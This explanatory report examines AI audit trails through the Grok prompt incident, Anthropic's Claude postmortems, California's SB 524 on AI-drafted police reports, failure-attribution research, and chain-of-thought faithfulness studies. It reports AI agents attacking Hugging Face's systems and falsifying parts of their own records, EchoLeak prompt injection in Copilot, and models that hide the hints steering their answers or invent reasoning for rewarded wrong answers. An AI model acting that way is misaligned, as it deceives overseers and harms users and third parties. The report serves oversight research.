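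If the person who asked Grok about HBO had saved the question, the reply and the time of each, the log would contain an ordinary question and an answer that changed the subject. A new instruction would explain that, but so would a new version of the model, odd training data or a search tool that had returned the wrong page. Logs from other users would have helped a little. If Grok raised the same topic in answers about baseball, video games and HBO, all on the same day, the cause was probably something the conversations shared, but the logs could not have identified it.

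When some users asked Grok, it responded that its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the genocide narrative (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*). When CNBC asked, it denied having such instructions (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI's later statement fits the first answer better, but nobody outside the company could have known that at the time, because both answers were output from the same model.

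xAI could compare the prompt before and after the change, which was enough to establish what had happened. Finding out who was responsible required a different record. xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, but it did not say who had made it. Even a complete interaction trail would not have named the person responsible.

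After the incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Other providers disclosed less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no disclosure for the leading models of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic published prompts that left out descriptions of some of the model's tools. Unlike Grok's users, the benefits office writes its own system prompt and can log each version, but it can't log anything its provider adds.

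### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse even though nobody had changed the model or its instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change on 29 August made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
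- On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration that sometimes gave high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the text. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
- Code released the same day exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, the most probable token could drop out of consideration altogether.

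A deployer's trail would have contained some of the symptoms, such as an easily spotted Thai word in an English sentence. But nothing in the recorded prompt would have explained that word, and running the prompt again might have produced a good answer. The compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

The routing fault was harder to see in any text. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people got repeated poor responses while others noticed nothing. To discover the cause, a customer would have needed a trail that recorded which server handled each request.

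Anthropic held more of the layers than its customers did, but its engineers could not freely combine them. Its privacy controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. This is good evidence that the text of prompts and responses can help engineers diagnose such bugs, and that restricting access to the text makes diagnosis harder.

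More access to conversations might not have solved the problem quickly. Anthropic also blames its own tests, which missed the decline users were reporting, and says it did not connect the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. A log of server types and quality scores, with no conversation text, might have been enough to find the routing fault. The company's remedies include more sensitive tests, run continuously on the live systems, and tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy, but it did not announce general access to conversations for engineers.

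### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems behind the March and April 2026 complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product built around the model. Anthropic's servers were working properly, and the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the program sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. Users found the results less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it added code meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April,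 Anthropic made the last change, adding a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. One evaluation later found that this line reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

One change altered a setting, another the conversation memory and the third the system prompt. They affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic also had trouble reproducing the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug from its staff, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

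In an unusually large outside analysis, Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before editing code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ judged these symptoms a close match for the causes that Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's postmortem did not confirm everything in her report. With enough session records, an outsider could detect and describe the change in behaviour, but the explanation came from Anthropic, which knew what it had released and when.

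In this case, unlike the previous year's, a fuller log kept by the customer could have helped them get close to the cause. Claude Code sent the effort level, the instruction to delete reasoning and the system prompt in its requests to the model. A log of the complete requests, rather than just the conversation, would probably have contained all three changes. A user who compared requests from 3 March and 5 March could have seen that the effort level had fallen, then raised it again to test whether that made the difference.

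Few users keep such logs, and Anthropic did not tell users about every change equally clearly. It explained the new effort level in a notice inside the product, but one commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that it had changed the system prompt without telling users. Others complained that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect. They could see this only in Claude Code's most detailed logs. A trail that records only one model for the whole session would be wrong about those tasks.

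### How a hash chain reveals later edits

Even a trail with every layer needs protection against later edits, which is why Ojewale and colleagues chain the hashes of their log entries. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, while changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find a second text that produces the same code. As a formula, the chain is:

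hᵢ = H(contentᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the benefits office keeps three entries from the hardship case. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | The hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The woman's file, including the note about 3 March | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Summary of the assistant's reasoning | Entry 2 and 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Recommendation to refuse | Entry 3 and a94b | 30d8 |

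After the woman appeals, someone at the office deletes the note from entry 1. An auditor recalculates that entry's hash and gets e2f5 where the log has 7c1e, so the edit is obvious. The person who deleted the note could replace 7c1e with e2f5, but then entry 2 would fail the check, because its hash depends on 7c1e. Correcting entry 2 would make entry 3 fail.

Someone with control of the whole log could recalculate all three hashes. The forged chain would be consistent but would end in a different hash, say 5b66. The auditor can detect the forgery only if somebody outside the office already has a copy of the original final hash, 30d8. The auditor can also use that copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that passes every check. Because a hash does not reveal the text behind it, the office could send its latest hash to an outside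 body every evening without disclosing anything about its applicants.

None of this ensures that the log is accurate or complete. If the case-file program had returned another woman's file, the chain would protect the wrong file just as securely. If the provider's summary had left out the missed appointment, the chain would show only that nobody had changed the summary since it was logged. And if the logging software had never recorded the system prompt, the chain would have no broken link to reveal the omission.

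Grok's prompts, which xAI publishes on GitHub, are a real example. GitHub uses Git, software that links each saved version of a project to the previous one by hash. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that line in the published history and could not find it. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically. The hash chain could have revealed a later change to a published prompt, but not that xAI had never published this one. Willison noticed the omission because xAI had quoted the line elsewhere. The auditor of the benefits office would similarly need a second source, such as the case-file program's list of the files it had sent to the assistant.

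## What readers can reconstruct from a trail

Trails are most useful for showing what happened and who contributed. AI-drafted police reports are a good test because each sentence in the finished report has only two likely authors, the software and the officer.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon Enterprise, turns the audio from an officer's body-worn camera into a draft report. An investigation by the digital rights group EFF found that it uses a variant of ChatGPT and does not process the video. The draft contains bracketed placeholders, which officers can replace with what they saw or delete. The officer corrects the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the text into the report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

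After that, only the officer's memory can establish which sentences the software wrote. An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company does not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that an officer who uses a word processor does not have to save every draft either. EFF rightly rejects the comparison, because Draft One, unlike a word processor, writes some of the report's sentences itself.

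Axon keeps a usage log that records when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all the reports written with Draft One's help. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce such a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office could, because it adds a line about Draft One to every report that uses it. A search for that line found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

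The police in Frederick, Colorado, also struggled to find their Draft One reports when a journalist asked for them. Axon, the provider, then exported the data from its internal records, which held information about the reports that the department could not look up itself.

### What California now requires

California responded in 2025 with SB 524, which adds a section on AI to the state's Penal Code. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the text. When an officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report, the police agency must have:

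- a prominent notice in the report that names each AI program and states that AI wrote some or all of the text;
- the officer's signature, confirming that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
- the first draft, defined as the initial text that AI alone produced;
- an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage that went into the report.

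The agency must keep the first draft and the audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report, but it does not have to keep the prompt, the model version or the officer's successive edits. On a literal reading, if an officer dislikes the first draft and generates another, the agency has to keep only the first, even though the signed report is based on the second.

Suppose a report describes a man making a threatening gesture during a traffic stop, and his defence lawyer obtains the signed report, the first draft and the footage. If the gesture isn't in the draft, the officer probably added it, and the lawyer can ask about it in court. If it is in the draft, the Draft One software generated that sentence from sound alone. Either way, she can watch the video to check whether the gesture happened.

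Deletions may be even more useful to her. If the draft records the man saying that he couldn't hear the officer's order, and the signed report leaves this out, she can find the omission by comparing the two. Otherwise, she could have found it only by listening to the recording. She can also check how the software interpreted the conversation. EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, which the software might write up as agreement.

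The lawyer learns much less from a sentence that is the same in both texts because, as with the caseworker's signature, she can't tell whether the officer checked it. This is a real concern, because a bug that Axon told the Frederick police about had let officers get around the company's safeguards against unread reports at least three times. Axon's log could help a little, since a signature 40 seconds after the software produced a three-page draft would suggest that nobody had read it properly. But a long gap doesn't prove that the officer was reading. The lawyer also can't tell whether reading about a threatening gesture led the officer to remember one.

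The law also limits how she can use the comparison. A draft is not legally an officer's statement, so she probably can't present a changed sentence as the officer changing their story. The agency must keep the draft, but the section does not specify when it must give the draft to the defence, so the ordinary rules on evidence govern that.

Even so, the law achieves much of what its supporters wanted. In *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said that judges, juries, attorneys and the accused deserve to know who wrote the police report. Readers can tell who wrote most sentences by comparing the two texts.

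Whether they do so in practice depends on compliance. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as designed at the time, did not keep what the law required. To comply, Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using Draft One. EFF said it would monitor what they did. The section itself sets no penalty and assigns no one to inspect.

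An outside auditor could start by searching a department's reports for the mandatory notice and asking for the first draft of each report that contains it. This would expose missing drafts, but it would overlook any report whose author left out the notice. To find those, the auditor would need a separate list of who used the software, like the one Axon had for Frederick.

### The decisive step in a failed run

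A police report passes from the software to the officer once, but in a long agent run, several agents may hand work to each other dozens of times. Readers can easily see which agent took each step because the trail normally labels it. Deciding which step made the run fail, which researchers call failure attribution, is much harder.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the film *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent overlooked it and counted the eleventh film among the top ten instead. At step 19, the run gave the answer as five, when the correct answer was six. A reader can trace the wrong answer to step 16 with near certainty, because the trail contains both the table and the agent's misreading of it.

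Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps to follow from the correction. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The original action is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

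If several actions meet this condition, the earliest one counts. In the film example, correcting step 16 would produce the right answer, and there was nothing to correct at step 12.

Applying this definition takes more than a record of events, because it depends on whether the run would have succeeded if one step had been different. People who only read the trail have to judge that without testing it. This is easy when the error is a miscounted film, but much harder when an agent chose a poor search term at step 5 and the right page might not have existed anyway.

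To test how well people and models can diagnose failures from logs, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts divided the logs among themselves, discussed every label that one of them was unsure about, and then checked each other's work. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined average of about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

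Language models then attempted the same task by reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. At best, they named the responsible agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

### How much better readers became in 2026

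Models have since improved considerably. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the whole log for 126 of the 184 failures, leaving out a group with much longer logs. Deng and colleagues instead changed how a model reads the log. Their method, DeFA, first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and finally picks the decisive step.

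Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on part of Who&When Pro, a successor dataset of 12,326 runs with deliberately planted errors. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate collection of 220 failures that records what each agent received as well as what it produced.

| Test | Failed runs | Reader | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
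| Zhao and colleagues | 126 of the same | GPT-5.5 | – | 45.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 126 of the same | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, repeated runs | – | 45.2–50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 with planted errors | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 85.4% (89 runs) | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 others | Model that searches the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |

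Random guessing would have found the right step in 11.9% of Zhao and colleagues' runs, so the newest models are clearly getting useful information from the log. They still miss the decisive step about half the time, but many of the misses are close. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, without DeFA, it named the exact step in only 17.9% of cases but was within one step in 46.7%. A near miss may be good enough for an engineer who wants to know where to start reading, but it is not enough to decide which of two agents or companies was at fault.

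The high scores on planted errors should be read with caution. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because models already attribute almost all of the errors in them correctly. But a planted error can stand out in ways that a natural one does not. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple rule detected one set of their own planted faults perfectly from a mark left by the editing. The 52.7% on natural failures is therefore a better guide to what a reader can expect after a real incident. Even on the planted errors, DeFA classified the kind of mistake correctly in only 41.0% of runs, so it often found the right place without identifying what had gone wrong.

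Real runs may also be longer than the logs in Who&When, which contain 22.2 messages on average. *SearchAuditor* (2026) introduces 1,243 expert-annotated failed runs by agents that carry out extended searches, and describes these runs as far longer and noisier than those in earlier collections.

### Why readers often blame a step that is too late

In one Who&When failure, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It then spent many steps trying to recover and went wrong again. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to explain why readers often blame the wrong step. A single wrong click looks unremarkable, while the failed attempts to recover produce error messages and contradictions. A reader who judges each step separately will tend to blame the most conspicuous one, which is often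 a consequence of the original mistake.

To address this, the researchers use a small open model to score how unusual each step in the log is. They then use the model's attention, the internal weights that control how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to estimate which earlier steps each later step depended on. A step that looks ordinary gets a higher score if suspicious later steps relied on it. With one nine-billion-parameter model, this method found the decisive step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When logs and 34.5% of the longer ones. The best rival method using the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%, respectively.

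The attention weights come from the model that reads the log, which may not be the model that ran the task. They help organise the reading of the log but do not show what happened inside the original agent. Larger models are also not reliably better at reading logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters identified the correct step in the shorter logs less often than a model from the same family a third of its size.

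Readers also appear to diagnose failures more accurately from fuller trails. Chen and colleagues gave the same reader the same failures with and without parts of the record. When it saw only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the system description, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. For example, if an agent reports a wrong figure, a log of outputs can't show whether the agent misread a correct source or copied an incorrect one.

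Letting the reader rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only slightly further, from 30.3% to 33.3%. These figures come from tests in which the reader knew the correct answer to the original task. When the reader did not know the answer, step accuracy on the full record was 26.1%. An auditor reviewing a disputed benefits decision may not know the correct answer either, because that is what the parties disagree about.

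### When experts read the same trail differently

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and labellers do not always agree with each other. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Models also disagreed in *ReCast* (2026), where three leading models each tried to identify the step that caused the failure in 1,496 runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on 346, and people had to settle the remaining 384.

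Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that there is often no single right answer to which step caused a failure. They had three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, mark every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 logs. The experts worked independently, explained each choice and described what the agent should have done. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a log from a hand-built system and about 14 on one from an automatically assembled system, which came to roughly 346 hours altogether. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

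Analysts can disagree about which step caused a failure, which In and colleagues attribute to different ideas of how the agents should have worked. One analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web before writing any code, so she blames the step where coding began. Another considers either order acceptable and blames a later bug. In their view, earlier tests made models look worse than they were by accepting only one step as correct.

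To test the idea, In and colleagues ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.79 on the automatically assembled systems, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On the hand-built systems, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

The argument is persuasive for some failures, but reasonable people probably differ about the cause less often than it implies. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict reader and a lenient one would mark different steps even if they agreed on why the failure happened. Some failures also have a clear cause. For example, anyone who compares the two film lists will blame step 16.

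Readers can also disagree because they use different rules for assigning responsibility. Zhang and colleagues assign it to whoever made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if catching the error was that checker's job. Suppose the benefits office later accepts that it should have paid the woman with the electricity bill. Under the first rule, the assistant made the decisive error, because a correct recommendation would have led to payment. Under the second, the caseworker did, because she was supposed to check the recommendation before signing.

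Both readers could agree on every event and still assign blame differently. Extra logging would not settle the disagreement; the office has to decide what it expects of its caseworkers.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

A person can read the logs from the experiments in half an hour. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They left a record far too large for anyone to read. OpenAI let three outsiders examine it, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their materials and methods in unusual detail.

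They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning traces that OpenAI does not give its customers, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so reading even one of those in full could have taken a person weeks.

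Much of their effort went into checking whether the record was complete. They picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. In the first set of about 285 transcripts, they found the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. A new sample of 100 messages suggested that the agents in the broader set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts still lacked a small part of what the agent had done.

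This check was possible only because the investigators had a second record of the same events. They also had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so the investigators could test their estimates. Some records were also unreliable because the agents had falsified small parts of them.

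The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check, and they made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

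The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that the behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. Such an error is harder to catch than a wrong number, because someone who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

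Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI readers. Both judgements seem right, and they suggest dividing the work so that AI readers search the huge record for passages that might matter and people read those passages in context before relying on them. The investigators tried to work this way but could check only part of the analysis, and they are less sure of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

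The investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers, so they could not rerun the same situation on it with one thing changed. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators state that no removal affected their conclusions except where they note it. From the transcripts and the message board, they could still reconstruct a detailed sequence of events and identify the author of almost any message. They also inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning traces, which is less certain.

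### What investigators need developers to keep

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers store a fuller record than they include in an incident report, in case of an investigation. The report can contain redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and non-sensitive settings such as the temperature. The company would keep the fuller record and give it to investigators on request.

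Ezell and colleagues recommend that the fuller record include the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first one's work. Chen and colleagues' results support this, since their reader was much less accurate without the inputs. Ezell and colleagues also recommend a change log for each new version, covering training data, training methods and the surrounding code. The postmortems on Claude Code show how useful such a log can be when users notice that something has become worse but can't tell what.

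Their advice on tools covers more than a normal trail records. Developers should record what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, any errors, and how the agent got access. They should also record the tool's state before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping basket, because the agent's own log may not contain this. For example, a series of browser snapshots might not show that the user had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. For the hardship case, the equivalent would be the complete file in the case-file program, including any pages the program did not send to the assistant.

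Investigators sometimes need to recreate the incident, so Ezell and colleagues ask developers to prepare secure ways for them to use the same model version in the same software environment, such as on-site access.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could expose a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Outsiders cannot tell from the public advisories whether Copilot failed to recognise the malicious instructions or recognised them and complied anyway, and the two failures could need different repairs. To investigate, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the history of Copilot's defences.

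They suggest that companies store complete logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation becomes necessary, and set longer periods for riskier uses, such as helping people make financial decisions. They cite Anthropic's 2025 default of 30 days as a model for the initial period. The woman in the hardship case appealed after ten weeks, so a 30-day log of her refusal would already have been deleted unless the office had classed benefits decisions as a riskier use. SB 524 avoids this problem by requiring the draft to be kept for as long as the report.

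## Whether the reasoning in a trail gives the real reasons

The overdue bill, the single bank statement and the missed appointment all appear in the reasoning trace for the hardship case. If the trace were reliable, an auditor could use these as a short list of possible causes, but the model may have based its recommendation on factors that are not in the trace.

### What faithfulness means

Stated reasoning is faithful to the extent that it names the factors that influenced the answer. Readers easily mistake other good qualities for faithfulness.

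| Quality | What it means | How the hardship trace could have it and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | A reader finds the reasoning convincing | One bank statement sounds like weak evidence of need, even if the appointment tipped the balance |
| Correctness | The facts and steps are right | The woman did miss an appointment and did send only one statement, whichever of them mattered |
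| Completeness | The reasoning names everything that mattered | A trace can lack this and still be partly faithful, by naming the statement and leaving out the note |

Mistakes in the reasoning can be a sign that it is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that calculates the perimeter of a triangle. It writes that the longest side is 16 cm, then adds the correct length of 13 cm to the other two sides without mentioning the correction. The final answer is right, so it can't have come from the written steps.

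Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of faithfulness than the one above. They require the reasoning to be sound, to affect the answer and to disclose all the relevant causes. Their critics treat completeness as a separate matter, and much of the dispute over reasoning traces is about whether faithfulness requires it.

### How the hint experiment works

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with the trace. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves:

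1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a different option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. They select the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of selected cases that mention the hint, divided by the number of selected cases.

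An invented test has 100 questions with four options each. After the researchers add the hint, the model keeps its answer on 60 questions, switches to the hinted option on 30 and switches to another option on 10. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 30 cases where it switched to the hinted option, so the faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%.

Some of those 30 answers might have changed even without the hint. The two options that nobody hinted at gained about five answers each, so the hinted option probably gained about five by chance too. If the reasoning in those five cases did not mention the hint, the rate among the other 25 is 12/25, or 48%.

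The rate also ignores the 60 unchanged answers. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 20 of them, only to reject it, the hint would have changed the answer in only 12 of the 32 cases where it was mentioned. A reader who finds a mention in a trail wants to know whether the thing mentioned influenced the answer, but the experiment measures how often actual influences are mentioned.

### Anthropic's results in 2025

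The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint in the prompt had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude to use its reasoning more on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Faithfulness rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings the hint appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Their reasoning often contained invented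 arguments for the wrong answer instead.

Newer models have since replaced both models in the main test. Anthropic also pointed out that its questions were multiple-choice and easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

### Young's tests of twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints favoured a wrong answer. Five were pieces of text: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, a tag in the question's data, a statement of what the automatic grader expected, and an answer from a stolen key.

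These five hints moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs. Young used a Claude model as a judge, and it found that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

Disclosure also varied with the type of hint. The reasoning mentioned the stolen key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. But this order may not hold elsewhere. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models mentioned leaked answers only 1–3% of the time and a user's opinion 17–47% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume a model will disclose one kind of influence because a different model did.

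For DeepSeek R1, Young measured 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. In a companion paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The methods differed most when the hint was a professor's opinion. The rate was 97.3% when certain phrases counted as proof of disclosure, but 53.9% when the reasoning had to depend on the hint. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but in many cases the judge did not classify the argument as depending on the professor's view.

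Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a single trace is faithful. DeepSeek R1 was asked what to do about an 87-year-old patient who refused insulin, and the prompt included what looked like hidden grading code that marked B as correct. The trace mentioned this code several times, but its reasoning kept favoring C and concluded with C. The model then answered B. One judge model rated the reasoning faithful because the code appeared in it and would explain the switch. Another rated it unfaithful because the trace included arguments against using the code.

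### What the final answer leaves out

A model's final answer reveals much less than its reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted answer.

| Reasoning trace | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions it | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits it | 55.4% |
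| Omits the hint | Mentions it | 0.5% |
| Omits the hint | Omits it | 11.8% |

In an extreme case, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 final answers.

The word search probably exaggerates the gap. Its keywords included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear in several thousand words of reasoning about physics without referring to any hint. A final answer to a multiple-choice question is also much shorter, so it has less room for reasons. Even so, the gap is large enough that if the benefits office kept only responses, it would lose most of the clues in the traces, and it couldn't recover them from a provider that withholds the raw reasoning.

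### Newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Anthropic reported that some of its later models hardly used such hints any more, which left the company without a good test of faithfulness. In August 2026, researchers repeated the experiment on thirty models, including ten Claude, ten GPT and four Gemini models. All thirty still followed some incorrect hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than the ones Anthropic tested in 2025.

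Every model disclosed hints more often when they led to wrong answers than when they led to right ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points. It fell to 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help, but every model still showed a gap. This suggests that Young's figures, which are based only on wrong hints, may be too optimistic for everyday use. Most of what a model reads in a case file is presumably accurate and useful, and the model may be less likely to mention that it influenced the answer.

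The newest GPT models tested, the GPT-5.6 family, followed incorrect hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. But the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models. A summary can leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned, so the figures for these models are not directly comparable with those for models whose reasoning could be read in full.

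### Asking the model afterwards

A caseworker might ask the assistant whether the missed appointment affected its recommendation. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this as part of 9,154 trials on 11 models. In the 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions, the reasoning mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. This rate can't be compared with Young's 69.7% because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning. In 99.4% of the trials, the model replied that it had noticed one.

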